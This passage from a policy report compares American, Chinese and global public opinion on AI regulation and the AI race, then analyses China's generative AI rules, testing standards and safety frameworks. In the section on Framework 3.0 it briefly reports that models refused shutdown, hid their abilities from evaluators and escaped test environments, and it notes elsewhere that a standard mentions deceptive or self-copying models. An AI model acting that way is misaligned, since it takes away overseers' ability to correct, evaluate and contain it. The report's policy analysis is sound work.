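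More Americans want stronger AI regulation than weaker regulation, but many are unsure. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, includes a 2025 survey across the 50 states that asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41 percent answered "not far enough", 27 percent "too far", and about a third were unsure. Party affiliation made little difference. The question did not mention any particular rule, so people worried about electricity bills and people worried about a rogue AI system could both have answered "not far enough". People who want stronger regulation also may not change their vote over it.

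### Opinion on the AI race

American leaders often argue that the United States must develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China, but the public is less committed to that goal. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans, 54 percent considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

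Opinion differed even more by age. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56 percent said that leading in AI was at least very important, compared with only 26 percent of those under 30. Older Americans were also the most likely to think that federal regulation would not go far enough, at 51 percent. Similarly, graduates were more likely than other Americans both to value leadership in AI and to worry that regulation would be too weak. The figures come from separate surveys, so they don't prove that the same individuals hold both views, but they are evidence against a simple split between Americans who want to win the race and those who want safety. Neither survey required people to choose between the two, as experiments can.

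Americans also have no settled view of which country is ahead in AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing it, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. But in a 2026 survey by Public First, a London consultancy, 51 percent of American respondents thought their own country was leading, 24 percent thought China was and 25 percent did not know, according to Futurism.

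Pew let respondents call the two countries equal, but that explains only part of the difference between the polls. Removing that option should raise the share choosing each country, yet the share choosing China was lower in the poll without it, so the wording or the samples must also have differed. An American president could cite a recent poll to claim either that voters feel the country is falling behind or that they feel it is winning. Beliefs that vary this much between surveys are unlikely to limit what leaders do, and leaders may find them fairly easy to change.

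Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them more people put China ahead in the AI race than the United States. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes this as a clear majority in each of the 11 countries. But Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as at least 40 percent, which suggests that in some countries China came first without a majority. Public First did not poll in China, so its results cannot show whether Chinese people also think their country is ahead or feel that it still has to catch up.

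### Trust in governments to regulate AI

People's trust in their government to control AI matters more for this question than their trust in AI itself. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the largest comparison, a Pew survey of 25 countries that did not include China. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone, face to face or, in Australia, mainly through an online panel. It also surveyed two samples of Americans, 3,605 people in March and 5,023 in June.

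In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. Americans and Italians were the most concerned, at 50 percent, and South Koreans the least, at 16 percent. Pew also asked how much people trusted various governments "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". A median of 55 percent had some or a lot of trust in their own country, compared with 89 percent in India and 22 percent in Greece. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their country and 47 percent did not.

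In spring 2025, Ipsos asked a similar question of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and Stanford HAI includes the survey in its chapter. On average, 54 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31 percent, and highest in Singapore, at 81 percent. Ipsos gave Stanford some Chinese data for 2025, but the published results on trust in government regulation again have no figure for China.

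The surveys by Pew, Edelman and Ipsos include no published figure for how much Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI. Commentators who infer this trust from the 87 percent who trust the technology are relying on the answer to a different question.

The two surveys' results also differ in places where respondents have little to fear. In Argentina, 33 percent of respondents in Pew's survey trusted their country to regulate AI, while 61 percent in Ipsos's trusted their government to do so. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 23 percent of Argentines chose. If wording and method can move the result by 28 points in a democracy, some of the oddities in Chinese polling may also be unrelated to repression.

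These questions partly measure approval of whoever is in power. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and those who leaned Republican trusted the country to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and those who leaned Democratic. The American numbers could therefore change after an election even if AI policy stayed the same.

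Public trust in foreign regulators can affect whether an international agreement could win acceptance at home. In the United States, 13 percent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and 76 percent did not. A president who signed an agreement with Beijing would have to persuade that majority. Inspections might ease their doubts, but an exchange of promises probably would not.

In 2025, people elsewhere also trusted China less than the United States to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries, a median of 27 percent trusted China, 37 percent trusted the United States and 53 percent trusted the European Union. These figures may already be out of date, because people who liked a country were more likely to trust it as a regulator and views of the two countries have since changed. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026),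 which surveyed about three dozen countries between February and May that year, found that China had become more popular than the United States in many of them.

### Whether trust gives a government a free hand

Chinese leaders may face pressure over AI even though these surveys show that the public trusts it. People may trust a technology because they expect the state to step in if it harms them. If so, the government has to keep meeting that expectation, and the public would lose trust after a wave of AI layoffs with no official response. Higher trust in China than in the United States therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese leaders face less pressure over AI than American leaders do.

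In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was largest in Greece, where 51 percent of the excited group trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16 percent of the concerned group. Countries with higher trust of this kind also tended to have fewer people who were mainly concerned. The correlation was about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

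This could be because trust in the state makes people less worried about AI, but it fits equally well with some people being optimistic in general, about technology and governments alike. The link across countries also has large exceptions. About two thirds of Australians and Canadians trusted their country to regulate AI, yet nearly half of them were mainly concerned about AI.

Edelman came closer to testing the idea by asking what would make people more enthusiastic about using generative AI. In China, 69 percent chose an income safety net for people who lose their jobs to it, and the same share chose a requirement that employers retrain or redeploy displaced workers. In the United States, the figures were 54 and 51 percent. On these figures alone, Chinese respondents seem to care more than Americans about protection by the state.

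However, Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to agree with every item on the list. Sixty-two percent said they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they saw fewer stories about AI nightmares, compared with 38 percent of Americans. That 24-point gap is bigger than the gap for the safety net or for retraining. Chinese respondents may simply have been more inclined to say yes, or to become more enthusiastic for any reason. The answers show that protection would be popular in China, but not that trust in AI depends on it.

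Better evidence that Chinese trust is conditional comes from outside these polls. Truex links support for the Chinese government to rising personal incomes, and AI could end that rise for the workers it replaces. The outcry over delivery algorithms in 2020 also shows that people who speak favourably of their government to pollsters can still demand that it act against a particular use of technology. Neither example measures what people expect officials to do about AI. A survey could measure this by describing a wave of AI layoffs to some respondents, varying whether the government intervened, and then asking all respondents how much they trusted AI and the authorities.

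On the conditional reading, Americans' low trust in their government gives a president less to lose. People who doubt that the federal government can regulate AI may see little point in demanding that it try, and might prefer state laws, lawsuits or local opposition to data centres. Strong public concern could then lead to many constraints on AI in the United States without a federal frontier safety rule.

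National averages are a poor guide to the pressure Chinese officials feel. If AI took the jobs of 100,000 drivers and they all stopped trusting it, the share of China's 1.4 billion people who trust AI would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet county governments in the field experiment by Chen and colleagues became more responsive after a single vague threat of collective action.

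## What people choose when safety, innovation and international control conflict

Most people would like AI to be both safe and innovative, so asking about each separately reveals little about which they would give up. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, is closer to the decision a government faces. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran through online panels in December 2025, with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, or about 2,000 per country.

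Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. One pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

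Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, prefer governments to firms or want to keep the rules national, and we can't tell which from a single answer. But the experiment combined features at random, so when we estimate the effect of one feature, the effects of the others average out over the 128,151 pairs.

Respondents chose about 56 percent of proposals to strengthen safety and about 44 percent of proposals to strengthen innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. Each share is the *marginal mean* of that feature, which would be 50 percent if nobody cared about the feature. Respondents also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, by about 3 points each.

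The 12-point gap understates how often people put safety first. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so one was chosen and one rejected whatever respondents thought of that purpose. These pairs pull the averages towards 50 percent. When the purposes differed, the results imply that respondents chose safety about 61 percent of the time.

### Differences between countries

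The averages combine countries with very different results. The estimates below show how many percentage points more often respondents chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
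|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

When the two purposes competed directly, these figures imply that Americans chose safety about 65 percent of the time and Chinese respondents about 51 percent. The Chinese preference for safety was not quite statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.072), but it became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights. Its size matters more than its significance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points, and even the top of that range would be less than a fifth of the American preference.

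Careless answering is unlikely to explain this result, since 69 percent of respondents in China passed an attention check, compared with 57 percent in the United States, and the Chinese sample had the strongest preference of any country about who should make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on the growth that technology brings. If so, a Chinese government that relies on performance legitimacy gains less from choosing safety over innovation than an American government would.

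Chinese respondents may have hidden their real preferences out of caution about disagreeing with their government. This could more plausibly explain their support for national rules made by the government than their near-indifference between safety and innovation, because the Chinese government promotes both safety and innovation.

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. But they liked government regulation that promotes the industry almost as much as regulation that protects people. High support for "regulating AI" in a Chinese poll is therefore poor evidence that respondents want safety constraints.

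The preference for safety was 12 to 14 points for all three uses of AI. The preference for international rules was about 2 points for the workplace and for policing, but 5 points for warfare, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others. Chinese respondents, however, strongly preferred national rules for military AI, while Americans again had no clear preference.

### Trust, fear and social position

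People who trusted their government were neither more nor less likely than others to want AI regulated, once Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for other characteristics. This counts against the idea that a trusted government faces fewer demands for rules. People with more trust did have a stronger preference for government, rather than firms, to write the rules. Occupation did not predict support for regulation either, although managers and manual workers face different risks from automation. The question was about regulation in general, so a question about protecting jobs might have divided the two groups.

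Fear of AI was a better predictor of support for regulation and safety. People who considered AI a risk to society supported regulation more than those who considered it an opportunity, and more strongly preferred safety to innovation. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether these beliefs cause the preference, but if they do, a serious accident could increase demand for safety even in China, where respondents were the most optimistic.

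Officials who negotiate agreements are usually better educated and better paid than the people they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

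Nationality may explain part of the gap. About 35 percent of the Chinese sample had a high income, compared with 13 percent of the American sample, so the elite group may have included many Chinese respondents, who cared less about safety and more about government control whatever their status. The comparison is also weak evidence about actual decision-makers, because well-paid managers are in a very different position from members of the Politburo or the Senate.

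### Support for military AI

A government that restrains AI at home may still want it for its armed forces. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Taiwan, the United States and six in Europe) between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and three involved lethal force with varying amounts of human control.

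In every country the least popular use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89, while Americans gave it 4.31. The public therefore seems most likely to support an agreement limiting fully autonomous lethal weapons, but there is little sign of a general objection to military AI that would push governments towards wider limits.

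Across all six uses, the average rating was 5.39 in China and 4.88 in the United States. This is only weak evidence that Chinese people are more supportive of military AI, because statistical checks by Jungherr and colleagues did not justify comparing the two countries' overall averages directly. Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal in the conjoint experiment, which probably reflects how they use rating scales. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, far less than differences among people within the same country.

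Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for its military use, followed by hawkishness, meaning a willingness to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. This may reflect a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous and expect rivals to use it want their own army to have it too. Alternatively, some people may see AI as powerful, and therefore as both dangerous and useful. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

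The security dilemma would weaken the case that fear of AI makes treaties more attractive. A frightened public could demand strict rules for companies at home and more AI for the army, and its government could satisfy both demands without signing a treaty. But supporters of military AI were not hostile to international rules. People with more confidence in the international order were slightly more supportive of military AI, which was again the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

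### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules in the conjoint experiment, but a survey by RAND, an American research organisation, seems to show more enthusiasm for international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the answers of 2,000 US adults surveyed in March and April 2025. Of these, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale.

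The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above", which was the most common answer. Among the substantive options, multinational and public-private partnerships together received more than half of the choices.

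A partnership between Washington and an American company would count towards that majority, so the result does not show majority support for international control. The question also covered a different issue from the conjoint experiment. It was about who should run the most powerful systems, while the experiment was about the level at which rules should apply to AI in offices, policing and war. Someone could want an international laboratory to operate a superhuman system and still want Congress to regulate software that screens job applicants.

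The two studies also gave respondents different options. A RAND respondent who distrusted the federal government could avoid it by choosing a multinational partnership. The conjoint experiment varied who made the rules separately from the level at which they applied, so respondents could express that distrust without favouring international rules. RAND also let undecided people choose "none of the above", while the conjoint experiment forced them to pick a proposal, which pushes results towards an even split. These differences could explain the apparent contradiction even if opinion did not change during 2025.

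In the RAND survey, with other factors held constant, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government, rather than "none of the above", by about 14 percent and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 percent. It had no significant effect on the choice of a multinational partnership, but each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI raised the odds of that choice by about 23 percent. Concern about AI and concern about China therefore seem to lead Americans to favor different institutions.

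Reassuring people only about Chinese AI might not change this. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from rivalry with China in general.

### Learning what a rival is doing

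Polls that ask Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development suggest that most would accept slower development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research poll that explicitly mentioned China. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed still preferred stricter rules.

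The size of these majorities depends on how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority*, published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. The least popular version, national-security testing of the most capable models, was also the closest to a frontier safety rule.

In another poll, America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. The share who wanted policies for the fastest possible AI development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, still a minority. Because the same people answered twice, some may have changed their answer to fit what they guessed the pollster was looking for.

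Randomised experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who receive different information. In an experiment for *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), GovAI, an AI governance research centre, told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article urging investment to stay ahead, some read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others read an appeal to common humanity. Finally, all of them said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

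On average, Americans in the experiment weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Most did not treat the two as alternatives until they were warned about the danger of arming. That warning, which was about war, reduced support for military investment and was the only message with a clear effect. The nationalist article did little to change opinion.

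A later survey experiment, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel's *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), told people more directly what other countries were doing. It asked 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Support for developing them rose when respondents learned that rivals were already doing so. It also rose when allies were developing them, so fear of an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. People may take development by friendly countries as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable. Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) describes earlier research with a consistent result, in which public support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

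Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. News of a rival's programme may therefore make voters more willing to pay for weapons without making them less willing to accept a treaty. This result would give little support to a president who claimed that Chinese progress makes an agreement politically impossible.

There is less experimental evidence from China. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran the same experiment in China, the United States, Brazil and Germany. They varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The enemy's identity made no significant difference. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China, but people in all four countries responded similarly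 to the risks. That similarity is mildly encouraging for agreements, since the same safety argument could work in both China and the United States.

No participants in these experiments were told that a rival had accepted the same limit. Their response to that information would be the most useful evidence for predicting how people would react to an agreement, though it would depend on whether they believed the rival's promise. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development. An experiment could vary both the rival's promise and the means of checking it, such as inspections of data centres.

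### From survey choices to a signed agreement

The conjoint results suggest that the public in both countries could accept international safety rules. Based on the country estimates, people would choose an international proposal for safety rules made by governments over a randomly chosen alternative about 60 percent of the time in the United States and about 54 percent in China. In China, they would choose the same proposal at the national level slightly more often, 58 percent of the time. In Putnam's terms, public opinion does not seem to remove this kind of agreement from either government's win-set.

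A real agreement would include details that the experiment left out. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about rules agreed by many countries, without naming a partner, a cost or a method of inspection. They also did not define "safety", so respondents might have had different applications in mind, such as surveillance cameras or missiles. A treaty with Beijing that capped the training of powerful models would raise objections that respondents did not have to consider when choosing between short descriptions. It would also divide people along party lines once politicians took sides.

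Survey choices do not measure how much people care, while a company that expects to lose money from a rule has good reason to lobby against it. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the eight possible combinations of features with existing policies. They find that the least popular combination, national rules developed by firms and focused on innovation, roughly matches the American approach. The US government has pursued that approach despite its unpopularity. The Chinese government favors national, government-made rules, which is closer to what Chinese respondents prefer, but it may have shaped their opinions rather than followed them.

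On this evidence, an American president would gain more public approval from adopting safety rules than from making them international. Americans were nearly indifferent between national and international rules, so a president could sign or refuse an international agreement without going against a settled public preference. Chinese leaders would have a small incentive to keep the rules national, unless an agreement brought them something else their public valued, such as access to foreign chips.

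## China's rules on generative AI

Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment wanted their own government to write the rules for AI. It had already done so for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In July, it and six other government bodies issued a much milder final version, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The changes are good evidence of the government's priorities because officials had to decide clause by clause what to give up.

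### What changed between the draft and the final rules

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation of the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English copy of the final text, differ on six main points:

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
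| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Fixing faults | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it does not repeat banned output | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities |
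| Assessment before launch | Every service to the public | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |

The draft's scope is ambiguous in Chinese, and may have covered research only when it led to a public service. The final version removed the ambiguity by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without any duty under these rules.

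The draft's demand for true and accurate output was probably impossible to meet. Language models produce likely sequences of words and sometimes invent facts, so a provider could have been sure of complying only by not launching. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, has since acknowledged in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that decisions based on statistics cannot be absolutely reliable. The draft's standard for training data was just as unrealistic, since developers use far more text than anyone could check.

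Users also lost some protection. The draft required providers to prevent excessive reliance or addiction among all users, while the final version mentions only minors. The final version also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they typed and a clause requiring them to give their real identity. The draft had based the identity requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, however, which stayed in force.

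The political restrictions changed much less. Both versions ban content that promotes subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The final version dropped a broad ban on anything that might upset economic or social order, but added bans on harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. It also gave the authorities the power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Removing the 100,000 yuan fine (about $15,000) made little difference to large companies. The authorities kept the power to suspend a service, which could cost a company far more.

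Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, attributes the softening to Chinese leaders becoming more concerned with catching up than with control after ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration "greatly watered down" its draft and has reportedly been more accommodating to companies since then. The leaders also decided that a content regulator should not lead AI policy, and asked the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate it. Sheehan believes they did this in the second half of 2023, which was probably too late to explain the July text.

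The clauses that would have slowed developers changed the most, which fits his account, but the edits do not show whether the weak economy also played a part.

### What a provider does before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The same test determines who must file under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Services thus attract scrutiny because of their possible influence on the public, whereas a threshold for frontier safety would more naturally depend on computing power or dangerous capabilities.

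TC260 set out the details of the assessment in a technical standard published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A provider must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 items from the remaining data by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass.

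Next the provider tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of at least 1,000. For a separate test of refusals, the provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second.

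The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid all politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

Of the 31 risks, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as subversion, terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven the rights of individuals, and two the reliability of AI in sensitive uses such as medicine. None is about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. But the standard advises providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, though it sets no test or pass mark for these risks. China's first national standards on AI security, which followed in 2025, also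 concentrated on current harms, according to *AI Safety in China #21* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

The provider submits its results through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing. An application that calls a model another company has already filed needs only local registration. Once online, the application must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

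By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Providers completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025, so the process has not prevented rapid growth. But the totals count only services that got through, so they do not show how many the regulator turned away or how many companies changed a model to pass.

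### Labels, companions and ethics committees

Chinese regulators often start with a vague duty and make it precise over several years. Sheehan gives the labelling of AI-generated content as an example. The duty first appeared in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, and officials hardly enforced it. The rules on synthetic media then required a digital watermark on all generated material, plus a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. The present requirements, in place by autumn 2025, are a visible label for people and a hidden one in the file, and online platforms have to check for the hidden one.

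Labelling rules partly control content and partly protect users. Labels help pensioners recognise fake videos of relatives asking for money, and help the authorities trace fake videos of officials to their source.

The rules on human-like chatbots focus much more on protecting users. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the two. The draft applied to all human-like AI, while the final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final text instead requires the provider to take "necessary intervention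 measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Protections for children became stricter at the same time. The final version bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and replaces a single "minor mode" with different modes for different ages. It also bans content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October offered human-like interaction.

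As in 2023, regulators removed duties that would have been expensive for companies to carry out at scale. They were willing to be stricter about children, perhaps because this is popular with parents and does little to slow development of the most capable models. That motive is a guess, since Concordia AI's comparison covers only the text of the rules, not officials' discussions.

Regulators have made at least one set of rules stricter than its draft. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that condition. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The rules are binding and apply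 to research, which the 2023 measures exempt, so they come closer than the other rules to governing a dangerous model before its release. Committees could focus on weapons and loss of control or on privacy and bias, so the effect on frontier safety will depend on supporting standards, which two state institutes plan to write.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the amendments create no new binding obligations for AI developers. They mainly signal that the government wants both development and safety.

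### Severe harm in the safety frameworks

Chinese thinking about catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as more like a declaration of goals and principles. Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is much more detailed.

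*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines what changed in Framework 2.0. The framework warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It also called for human control at critical stages and for "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. The framework discussed the risks of such models, but the only remedy it offered was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

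Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026 and made preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It refers to reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. But it still calls innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese commitment to "AI safety" may include protection from American trade policy.

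Frameworks can lead to firmer rules. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards on that list have since taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of its deployment. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

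So far this has happened mostly with content and everyday security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's new working group on AI safety first met in March 2026, and that its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for the year included AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but also human-like chatbots and personal data protection. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a separate state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models dealt with data leaks and invented answers.

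Sorting the measures by what companies must actually do makes the imbalance clear:

| Measure | Binding duties on content | Binding duties to protect users | Binding duties on severe frontier harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Banned content, assessment and filing | Privacy, complaints, non-discrimination, overuse by minors | None |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Visible and hidden labels | The same labels | None |
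| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | None added | None added | None |
| Ethics review rules, 2026 | Depends on the committees | Depends on the committees | Possible, but depends on the committees |
| Human-like chatbot rules, 2026 | Banned content for minors | Age modes, parental consent, crisis response | None |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

None of the 24 articles in the 2023 measures mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. The content rules could still cover some of these risks, since a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might break the ban on terrorist material. But a filter that blocks the explanation does not show whether the model has the knowledge, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filter.

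By early December 2026 China still seemed to have no binding rule requiring developers to test for severe harm, but that may change. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the government was speeding up AI legislation and would create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that developers will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The commission also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under lighter rules. As recently as April, two articles in state media had argued against a comprehensive AI law, one of them on the ground that conditions were "not ripe".

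### Censorship or a basis for frontier safety

Many scholars regard the binding rules mainly as protection for the Party's control of information. Zou and Zhang find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content, and Sheehan and Singer say the core driver of China's binding AI regulations is control over politically sensitive content. The filing threshold and the test questions support this view. Regulators chose influence on public opinion as the reason to inspect a model, which would be an unlikely choice if they had been thinking mostly about catastrophe.

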